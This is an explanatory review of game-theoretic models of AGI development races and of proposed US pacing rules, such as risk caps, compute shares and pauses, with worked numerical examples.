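*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) returns to a one-shot race, but has each firm divide its money and computing power between safety and speed. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down, which makes it less likely to reach AGI first. When a fixed total of resources is split among more firms, more of that total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

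When enough firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while a firm that stays out and lets a rival win can expect −20. Each firm would rather win than let a rival win, but all of them would be better off if nobody raced. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, points out that this fits the behavior of AI executives who warn about the danger while investing heavily in development. The same logic gives such executives a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone.

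Whether limits on computing power help also depends on the point at which the bet turns bad. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at that point. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety.

An earlier model by one of the same economists, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), gives the opposite result about the effect of the number of rivals. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A single developer would take no risk. The table uses Polborn's formula for a case where winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe.

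| Chance that a 10% stronger technology beats one equal rival | Risk with 2 developers | Risk with 5 | Risk with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 42% | 32% | 21% |

Arthur Compton, a leader of the US atomic bomb project, said he would stop if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth was above about three in a million. In Polborn's model, two rivals who care ten times as much about survival as about winning can end up accepting a 42 percent chance of catastrophe, even in the best stable outcome. It is also always stable for every developer to abandon safety entirely, because once one has done so, the others cannot make themselves safer by holding back.

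The results differ from those of Armstrong's model because the two models make different assumptions about whether a losing team can cause a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. Each team wins less often when there are five teams than when there are two, so it has less reason to worry about its own safety. In Polborn's model, a developer's carelessness can kill it whether it wins or loses, so that deterrent stays roughly as strong as the field grows. Meanwhile, a small increase in strength improves a developer's odds less against nine rivals than against one. Polborn's assumption is probably more realistic, since several AI companies run powerful systems at the same time. But loosening restrictions uses no resources in his model, while real developers have to divide scarce computing power between safety and speed,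 as in the 2026 model. Neither Armstrong's model nor Polborn's is a good enough basis for deciding whether to merge AI companies or keep them apart.

### Safe or unsafe, with nothing between

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers can be only safe or unsafe. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy strategies that have earned others high payoffs. A safe developer pays a cost and advances one step per round. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and advances s steps, but has a probability p of causing a disaster. Here s is now a speed greater than 1. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, and developers who tie share it.

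In a short race the prize matters far more than anything earned along the way, and two comparisons determine what happens. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives s times as fast but survives with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off being safe if s × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

But a developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose to be safe only if p > 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives both boundaries. For unsafe developers who move 1.5 times as fast, they produce three regions:

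| Chance of disaster | What is best for developers together | What competition produces | Effect of making developers be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |

If unsafe developers move twice as fast, the boundaries rise to 50 and 83 percent. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarizes related work in which punishing every unsafe developer lowers welfare in some short races because it suppresses beneficial innovation. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that regulators should treat long and short races differently, and that the races expected to end soonest need rules most.

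The claim that regulation is harmful below 33 percent needs a large qualification, because the boundaries count a disaster only as the loss of the reckless developer's own winnings. That may be reasonable for a product that fails and ruins its maker. If a disaster also killed bystanders, the lower boundary would fall, and for human extinction it would be far below 33 percent.

The two-way choice also hides small improvements in safety. In Armstrong's race, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the safety of a leader who is 0.2 ahead from 0.4 to 0.5. In Han's race, a comparable change might either have no effect or cross a boundary that switches all developers from unsafe to safe.

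Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar game on 338 people playing in pairs. Unsafe moves were 1.5 times as fast and paid more, but could raise the player's own chance of a setback to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The short-race boundaries would place each of these maximums in a different one of the three regions. Yet people were about as likely to play unsafe at 60 percent as at 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

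The state of the race mattered more. In the fullest version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that a player would move unsafely in the next round by roughly 80 percent. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the planned tests, which found no effect. Participants also had much less to lose than a company or government would. Still, the result is a reason for caution about every model in this section, since all assume that developers weigh the size of the danger carefully.

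### Which findings survive

Greater enmity raises the danger or leaves it unchanged in all three models that vary it (Armstrong's, Emery-Xu's and Stafford's). This is the most reliable result, and it holds whether developers choose once or repeatedly and whether or not luck matters. Anything that makes second place more bearable, such as sharing the benefits of AI, should therefore help. A related and almost as reliable result, found in Emery-Xu's and Polborn's models, is that developers usually give up more safety when a small advantage is more likely to decide who wins.

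Laggards are more reckless than leaders in some cases, but not all. In Armstrong's two-team race, the second team always chooses less safety than the leader, unless it doesn't care who wins or the lead is zero. People in the experiment also took more risks when they were behind. But in Stafford's model, a laggard waits instead if it has little hope of winning or little enmity toward the leader.

Neither the effect of the number of rivals nor the claim that information is dangerous holds in general. Armstrong and Emery-Xu agree that a race is safest when developers know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own, but developers who already know their own strength cannot return to that ignorance. For them, learning about rivals makes the race safer in some conditions and more dangerous in others. One-shot models also leave out an important use of information, which is to see a rival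 speed up and respond. Developers who can change speed at any moment may find it easier to hold back if they can check that others are doing the same.

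## Races in which developers choose their speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two competing firms that can change speed at any moment would both voluntarily hold back.

### Profit growth against danger

The model has these ingredients:

- A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).
- A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.
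- While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face the same hazard of a disaster that ends all profits for good. The hazard is either constant or grows with the distance above the threshold. There is no danger at or below it.
- A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.
- ρ is again the discount rate.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace, developing at speed g, they stay safe and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at the full rate α − β until disaster strikes. Measured against a firm's initial profit per unit of time, the two futures are worth

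pacing: 1 / (ρ − g(α − β)),

racing: 1 / (ρ − (α − β) + λ).

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing would be worth as much as it is on its actual path. If the real hazard is constant above the threshold, λ equals that hazard. If the real hazard grows with distance, λ is an average of it over the race, weighted toward the early part because firms discount the future.

Both firms do better by pacing together if

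λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the extra profit growth that they get from racing together instead of pacing together.

A firm may also face a rival that will race whatever happens. Slowing from full speed to the safety speed then costs the firm (1 − g)α in profit growth. The rival's effect on profits drops out, because the rival moves at full speed either way. A firm that is ahead therefore gains from slowing down for a while, even against such a rival, if

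λ > (1 − g)α.

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, which gives three regions. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing only its own.

| Effective hazard | Is racing forever an equilibrium? | Is pacing forever an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

Fudenberg and Koh derive these regions for Markov strategies, which depend only on the two capabilities and the threshold, not on past behavior. Letting firms punish past behavior still does not sustain permanent pacing in the top row. Each firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, so no threat can leave it with less.

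### When slowing down alone does not pay

In the middle region, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. With the same numbers, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, two level firms each get 0.4 if both pace and 0.3448 if both race, so pacing would leave both about 16 percent better off.

Now suppose one firm is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to the safety speed while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 time units. The leader's profit stays flat until then, because the gain from its own progress (0.5 × 2) equals the loss from its rival's (1). If both firms race from then on, the slowdown is worth

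(1 − e^(−0.6))/3 + e^(−0.6) × 0.3448 = 0.3396.

Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, and slowing down is worth 1.5 percent less if the rival ignores it, so the leader has no reason to slow down. But if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, 0.4 replaces 0.3448 in the calculation and the same slowdown is worth 0.3699, 7 percent more than racing.

Two firms that start out racing could therefore get stuck racing, although both would prefer to pace. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives modest support for this, because participants tended to stick with their early choices throughout the game.

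### What pacing requires from different starting points

The pacing strategy also covers firms that start above or below the threshold. Firms below it race until they reach it. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait now, wait later or never wait. Firms that are level with each other and slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, and then pace.

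Level firms that are far above the threshold race forever. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold and the other numbers stay the same, firms switch from pausing to racing at a distance of about 0.65. A pause from there would have to last 1.3 time units, with a 93 percent chance of disaster before it ended, so the firms would rather collect growing profits while they can. In this model, a pause agreement is least likely to hold when the danger is greatest.

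### Faster safety, more patience, and low risk

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because it reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. The table shows this for a constant hazard of 0.6.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Cutoffs | What firms do at a hazard of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 and 1.5 | Race |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Race or pace |
| 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | Pace |

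If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also has an opposing effect, making racing less dangerous because racing firms move away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the loss of the growth advantage at least offsets this effect, provided that each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the one before.

Patience favors pacing when the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later part. In the example with a hazard proportional to distance, the effective hazard is 0.47 at a discount rate of 7, 0.9 at a rate of 3 and 1.12 at a rate of 2. The same technology can therefore fall into any of the three regions, depending only on how much the firms care about the future. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the regions.

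Firms have less reason to pace when the risk is low. At a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 to each firm and pacing only 0.4. If they race forever, disaster is certain eventually and comes after 2.5 time units on average. At a hazard of 1.1, the same firms could pace forever with no danger. A safer technology can therefore make a disaster more likely, as in the models by Binder and by Stafford and colleagues.

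Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the only possible outcome if risk is low and firms discount heavily enough. Low risk alone does not always guarantee this. At a hazard of 0.4, the discount rate would have to be above 4.6. Below that, permanent pacing is still impossible, but their result does not rule out partial restraint.

### Why the best speeds are extreme

The firms can choose any speed from 0 to 1, but on these equilibrium paths they only race, pause, or move at exactly the speed of the safety threshold.

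This happens because each extra bit of speed changes a firm's prospects by the same amount as the last, so the firm does best at either full speed or a full stop, depending on whether more speed helps. The one exception is a firm at the threshold, which may do best to stay exactly there, because speeding up would take it into danger and slowing down would give up risk-free profit growth.

Developers would probably choose intermediate speeds if each increase in speed added more cost or danger than the last, as can happen in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version of step risk. The extreme speeds are therefore weak evidence that real developers should always either go at full speed or stop.

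### Models that rivals cannot see

So far, each firm has seen its rival's speed immediately. In practice, a firm can develop a model internally and release it months later. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between development and deployment. Profits and danger depend on deployed models, and a rival learns of a model only when the firm deploys it.

A firm that cheats on joint pacing can now race for L time units before anyone notices. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap of (1 − g)L that opened in the meantime. With a constant hazard λ, cheating is worth

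(1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(k + (1 − g)β),

where k = ρ − α + gβ + λ. The first term covers the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the open race that follows.

At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, k is 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4, and the value of cheating is

0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L).

Pacing is worth 0.4. Cheating is worth the same when e^(−2.4L) is 0.232, which gives a lag of L = 0.61. With a longer lag, each firm would cheat and joint pacing would collapse. At this lag, a cheating firm ends up 0.3 ahead, which makes its profit about 36 percent higher than if its rival had kept level.

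| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Permanent pacing is impossible below a hazard of 0.5, even with perfect transparency. At a hazard of 1 or more, secrecy does not undermine pacing, because a firm would rather stay on the threshold even if its rival would never find out that it had left.

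The time unit is arbitrary, and these numbers are hard to match to AI. If firms discount by 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit makes each unit 30 years long, and 0.61 units is about 18 years. Profits in that example also grow very slowly. A version with faster-moving rivals gives a more useful sense of scale. If, per year, α is 1, β is 0.95, the discount rate is 10 percent, the hazard is 5 percent and g is still 0.5, the same formula gives a maximum lag of about seven and a half months. Most of what one firm gains in this version comes at the other's expense. These inputs are invented too, but they show that a delay of less than a year could determine whether pacing survives.

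Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that companies host outside evaluators, such as staff from METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems. In their model, this works by shortening how long anyone could cheat undetected.

The longest safe lag stays the same over time in this model because the top speed never changes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause together and finds that the time to respond to cheating shrinks as the pause continues. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up secretly if it began at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later.

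Cooperation in that example needs a response window of at least 6.9 months, so the countries can sustain it only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. These dates depend on assumed national payoffs and monitoring costs, but the general problem is serious for long pauses, because inspections that are fast enough in the first year may be too slow in the third.

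### When stopping is final

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and study firms that each want to stop, but only if the others stop too.

In this model, each of the two firms can only advance at full speed or stop permanently. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from the technology it has built, although a rival that continues can erode them. The danger depends on the most advanced technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

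If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology would stay at its present level. No firm goes past the upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

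Perfect information guarantees that the race ends, but disaster can still be likely before it does, especially when rivalry is strong. In one example, firms compete for a prize, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as technology advances. If the firms always split the market evenly, the lower and upper limits are both at a technology level of 1.0, and the chance of disaster on the way there is 22 percent. If a one-unit lead instead raises a firm's market share from 50 to 73 percent, the limits are 1.9 and 3.5. The chance of disaster is then between 44 and 78 percent, and in at least one equilibrium both firms reach the upper limit.

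Matters get worse if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. In another example, the hazard is constant at 1, the discount rate is 0.1, and the rates α and β are 0.5 and 0.25. If a firm takes more than 15 time units on average to notice its rival's stop, both firms racing forever is an equilibrium. If it takes less, every equilibrium ends in a stop. At the 15-unit boundary, the rival has only about a 6 percent chance of noticing before disaster, but that is enough to make stopping first worthwhile because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

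Firms that would all stop eventually can still delay stopping, since each would rather stop second. Fudenberg and Koh show that when monitoring is fast enough, this waiting pushes technology past the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the average lag in noticing what other firms do.

### Fast news can make distrust worse

A firm may also fear that its rival would never stop, whatever the firm did. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

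| Average delay in noticing a stop | What willing firms do |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 time units | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 time units | Always race forever |
| Below 0.56 time units | Can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow |

Shortening the delay from 3 time units to 1 destroys cooperation here. When news travels fairly quickly, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When news is faster still, a firm that stops first gets a quick response, which makes stopping first worth the risk. But even with instant news, the bound in *Racing to Ruin* allows up to a 30 percent chance at this level of trust that two willing firms never stop.

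In the pacing model, by contrast, a shorter lag never makes cooperation harder. Unlike a firm that stops for good, a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats, so it does not need proof before slowing down.

The better model for AI depends on the kind of restraint. A laboratory that slows down for a few months keeps most of its chips and staff, so the pacing model seems closer. Fudenberg and Koh argue that a firm that abandons development may find it too costly to rebuild its teams and infrastructure, which would make a long halt more like their stopping model. This is a reason for rivals who distrust each other to prefer agreements to slow down, which each side can reverse, over promises to stop forever. Fudenberg and Koh leave the case of firms that stop and later restart to future work.

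### Two firms, a known threshold, and profits only

Both models have only two firms, but several companies and at least two countries are developing advanced AI. Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit in their stopping model holds for any number of firms if each firm sees immediately when another stops. No similar result is available for the pacing regions or the lags.

In a model with three laboratories, Gan finds that when one holds back, its rivals only partly follow, so restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. With more laboratories, each one also requires a larger safety gain to accept another month of delay. But Gan's laboratories choose the share of compute for capability research once and cannot react later, so the model omits the threat of retaliation that sustains pacing. These results are a reason to doubt that pacing would be as easy with many firms,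 but not a conclusive one.

Fudenberg and Koh's model makes a larger simplification by fixing the speed of safety progress. Its firms can only wait for the threshold to rise, whereas developers in the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can spend more on safety. If the firms could pay to raise the threshold faster, pacing would become more attractive, but each might wait for the other to pay because both would benefit.

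The firms also know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about which systems are safe, so a developer that sincerely believes it is pacing could look to its rival as if it were cheating. If the rival responded by racing, the agreement would collapse even though nobody meant to break it. Better monitoring of capabilities would not prevent this, because the disagreement would be about how much capability is safe.

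The firms care only about profits, so an arrangement that suits both of them may still be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which two firms cooperate by taking turns to race, one waiting while the other races. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they still spend time above the safety threshold. This equilibrium can arise with a constant hazard in the middle region if a racing firm's profits grow faster than the discount rate and the hazard combined, as in the yearly example above.

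A small concern for outsiders can reverse the result for low risk. At a hazard of 0.4, racing instead of pacing gains the two firms a combined 0.033, measured in one firm's initial profit per time unit. At a discount rate of 3, the eventual disaster counts for 0.4/3.4, or 0.118, of an immediate one. A planner who counted both firms' profits would therefore prefer pacing if a disaster's harm to everybody else exceeded 0.033/0.118, or about 28 percent of one firm's initial profit in a single time unit, and the harm from human extinction would be vastly greater than that.

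## Risk ceilings, deadlines and compute shares as rules

A government that wants AI development to go slower than profit-seeking firms would choose has to impose a rule, and inspectors have to be able to check compliance with it. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes four such rules for the United States. The group drew them up in about a week and calls them tentative.

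### The four options

The table gives the group's example values, along with Gan's account of what a regulator would have to observe.

| Rule | Example | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What the compute is doing, and whether the company publishes its safety work |
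| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the company uses for AI research |
| Risk cap | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

The AI Futures Project would start with the pause as a stopgap, because a pause needs the least preparation. It would then use either the compute shares or the lag, but not both. The risk cap would come last.

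Each rule has loopholes. Before or during a pause, a company could stockpile training data for later. Under a rule that reserves a minimum share of compute for customers, it could have a customer generate training data and sell it back. The proposal would therefore stop companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

The safety share is harder to enforce because much AI research improves both safety and capability. The group would require companies to publish the code and results, so a company that used this compute to make its models stronger would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make those experiments less useful. The group suggests starting the share at about 5 percent and raising it to 25 percent once the system works.

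The lag matters most if AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, so people who doubt this will happen would give up little by agreeing to the lag. Inspectors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether that work counted as AI research.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk cap would be best. A company could meet it by switching to a safer method that needs ten times as much compute, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. A rule based on compute shares rewards neither step. But a risk cap is the easiest rule to abuse. Companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Nobody could easily prove bias, because the estimates are matters of judgment.

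The 1 percent figure comes from the group's judgment that regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Divided evenly across three companies and 18 months, that is 0.95 percent per company per month. If regulation stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same total would allow each company only about 0.6 percent a month.

Both figures are very high by the standards of other industries. The group points out that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

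### Promising a ceiling and a deadline together

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for each level of capability. The deadline is 12 months after that level would arrive at full speed. The 12 months come from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted.

The regulator has to commit to both a risk ceiling and a deadline before it knows how productive safety research is. If that research is unproductive, staying under the ceiling could take years longer than the deadline allows.

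Gan's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety research, the last model in the 18-month takeoff would create a hazard of 2.82 a month from use alone. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve the hazard nearly six times.

A laboratory can build that knowledge only so fast. Raising safety research's share of compute 20-fold, from the usual 5 percent to 100 percent, makes learning only 2.74 times faster, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the share. The learning rate can therefore rise from its usual 0.086 a month to at most 0.236, at which the hazard halves every 2.9 months.

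Let h be the final model's hazard without safety research, c the ceiling and m the fastest rate of learning. Let a be the true productivity of safety research, with a = 1 for the value that Gan fitted to the scenario. The takeoff must then last at least

T = ln(h/c) / (a × m)

months. With the scenario's numbers, ln(57) is about 4.05, and T is 17.2 months if a = 1.

The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months, so the laboratory can keep both promises only if a is at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, whatever rule it follows and whatever order it works in. The true minimum is probably higher, because this figure assumes that safety research uses all the compute for 30 months, leaving none for development.

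A regulator who cannot rule out that safety research is less productive than the fitted value has to raise the risk ceiling or extend the deadline. With a one-year deadline, the lowest ceiling the formula allows is about 2.7 percent a month per company if research might be half as productive as the fitted value, and about 16 percent if it might be a quarter as productive. Keeping the original ceiling when research might be half as productive would require a deadline of at least 16 months.

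### Learning first, then replaying development

A policy that Gan calls learn-then-replay comes close to this minimum. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability. It then follows the original full-speed path, a year late.

The second phase takes a smaller share of the laboratory's compute because the total quadruples in the first year. Research that would have taken 50 percent of compute at the start takes 12.5 percent a year later. If the other 87.5 percent goes to safety, learning during development is nearly as fast as it was during the first year.

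This version keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The arithmetic has two parts:

- **Knowledge needed.** At full speed, step hazard doubles the danger from the final model. The laboratory therefore needs one more halving than in the earlier calculation, which raises the requirement from 4.05 to 4.74.
- **Knowledge produced.** At the fitted productivity, the two phases produce 0.086 × (2.74 × 12 + 2.59 × 18), or about 6.85.

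Dividing 4.74 by 6.85 gives 0.69. Gan leaves open whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

At the fitted productivity of safety research, learn-then-replay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. At a lower productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance. Gan compares this with the 75 percent figure for the fitted productivity, but at 0.69 Gan's formulas give a chance of about 88 percent at full speed.

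The guarantee does not depend much on compute growing during the first year. If compute stayed flat that year, development would still need half of it, and the required productivity would rise only to about 0.78.

Learn-then-replay depends far more on early lessons still applying to later models. If half the knowledge fades over the takeoff, it needs a productivity of 1.07, whereas the minimum for any rule is 0.49. A regulator who trusted the fitted value exactly could not then promise both things with this policy.

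### What customers give up

Customers receive nothing for 30 months under this version of the policy. Gan calculates that they lose all the value of AI services over the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years. The table compares this version with two cheaper ones.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it works | Loss over two years | Loss over five years | Chance of catastrophe at fitted productivity |
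|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then give spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 12 months, then give most spare compute to customers | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide spare compute between them | 1.00 | About half | 4.1% | 8% |

The second policy breaks the ceiling at the fitted productivity, because it needs a productivity of 1.08 to stay within the ceiling. Of the policies that do stay within it at the fitted productivity, the third costs the least. After the learning phase, the third policy allocates 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers.

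Better evidence about safety research could therefore cut customers' five-year loss from 13 percent to about 4 percent, if it let a regulator rule out all productivity values below 1.00 instead of only those below 0.69.

The five-year losses look small because most of the value comes late. Models are much better by then and companies have far more compute, so full-speed services are worth nearly 14 times as much over five years as over two. If the takeoff lasted 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers would lose 43 percent of the five-year value under the first policy.

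Even the 13 percent figure is probably too low. Gan assumes that compute grows 32-fold over the 30 months under every rule. A company with no paying customers during that time would struggle to buy that much compute unless investors or a government paid for it.

### Fixing the danger or fixing the dates

A risk ceiling limits the danger and lets the schedule adjust. With fixed compute shares, development takes equally long whether safety research works well or badly, so the danger varies instead. Gan compares this difference with an economics problem that Weitzman analyzed for regulators in general in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

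A regulator that wants cleaner air can order companies to reach a certain level of cleanliness, or it can set a price and let them decide how much to clean up. If the regulator knew all the costs and benefits, either method could give the same result. If it is unsure about costs, an order fixes the amount of cleanup but leaves the cost uncertain, while a price leaves the amount uncertain.

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices over orders is

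Δ = σ² × (C − B) / (2C²).

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of an extra unit. C is how quickly that cost rises as the amount increases, and B is how quickly the benefit of an extra unit falls. Orders are better than prices when B is larger than C, which means that the harm from missing the right amount grows quickly. In Weitzman's example, a rescue operation needs a certain number of flights. Too few would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless, so ordering the flights is better than offering a price and waiting to see how many planes come.

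The formula does not apply directly because neither a risk ceiling nor a compute share is a price. But the reasoning suggests setting a firm limit on whichever outcome would do the most harm if it went wrong. This favors a deadline if a rival would take a permanent lead as soon as the delay passed 12 months, and a risk ceiling if a little extra danger would be much worse than a few months' delay.

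The next table shows how the two kinds of rule perform in Gan's scenario. The compute shares are 25 percent for safety, 7.7 percent for capability research and the rest for customers. The AI Futures Project's example leaves only 5 percent for capability research. By Gan's formula, that share would delay the end of the takeoff by about 15 months and miss the deadline. In every row, Gan adjusts the hazards so that full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

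| Productivity of safety research | Delay under ceiling | Chance of catastrophe under ceiling | Delay under compute shares | Chance of catastrophe under compute shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

The ceiling works badly here because it limits the monthly danger rather than the total, which is what people care about. When safety research is weak, the laboratory slows down to stay just under the ceiling and remains there for years. Even 30 months at a hazard of 0.0492 a month gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan notes that a cap on cumulative hazard would limit the total directly, although a regulator would still need safety research to be productive enough to meet the deadline.

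A monthly ceiling can also forbid a much safer plan. If Gan's 12-month pause with extra safety research begins immediately, the chance of catastrophe is only 15 percent, but the monthly risk still exceeds the ceiling near the end of the takeoff. The pause would have to last 17.2 months to keep the risk within the ceiling.

The comparison is somewhat biased against ceilings, however. Gan's laboratory ignores the ceiling until it reaches it, then slows down just enough to comply. Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, so the outcome depends heavily on how far ahead companies plan. The model also leaves out the possibility that companies could switch to safer kinds of AI, which is the AI Futures Project's main reason for preferring a risk cap.

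The group also argues that compute shares add most of their extra time early, when models are weak, even though extra time is worth more later. Gan's results give this some support. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff, a risk ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe by 65 percentage points, and compute shares lower it by 63.

The effects of two other rules depend on where the compute comes from. A lag on research models slows development most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, the version Gan tests raises the chance of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points. A minimum safety share that takes compute only from customers cannot raise the risk this way, because it doesn't change the dates. At the fitted productivity, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 46 percent.

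Competition weakens that last result. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, a 25 percent safety share for all three lowers the chance to only 53.6 percent, probably because the laboratories respond to better protection by developing faster. A common rule on capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent.

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Gan's model implies that the accord will not slow the race.

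### Enforcing a limit on something nobody can measure

A risk cap requires a numerical estimate of the risk each company creates, and no existing method produces one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that an outside assessment by METR contains no numerical risk estimates.

Experts can disagree even about broad descriptions of the risk. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, with access to some unpublished material, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

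Assessors can still collect useful evidence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up its research. This evidence could help a regulator decide that one company is more dangerous than another, but converting it into a monthly probability would take further judgment.

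Outside assessment is also new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot as a step toward a method that others could repeat, and calls for clearer standards on what companies must disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative risk thresholds with numerical ones.

A year without a catastrophe would not establish the monthly hazard either. A company would have an 82 percent chance of such a year if the hazard were at the ceiling of 1.6 percent a month, and a 70 percent chance if it were 3 percent, nearly twice the ceiling.

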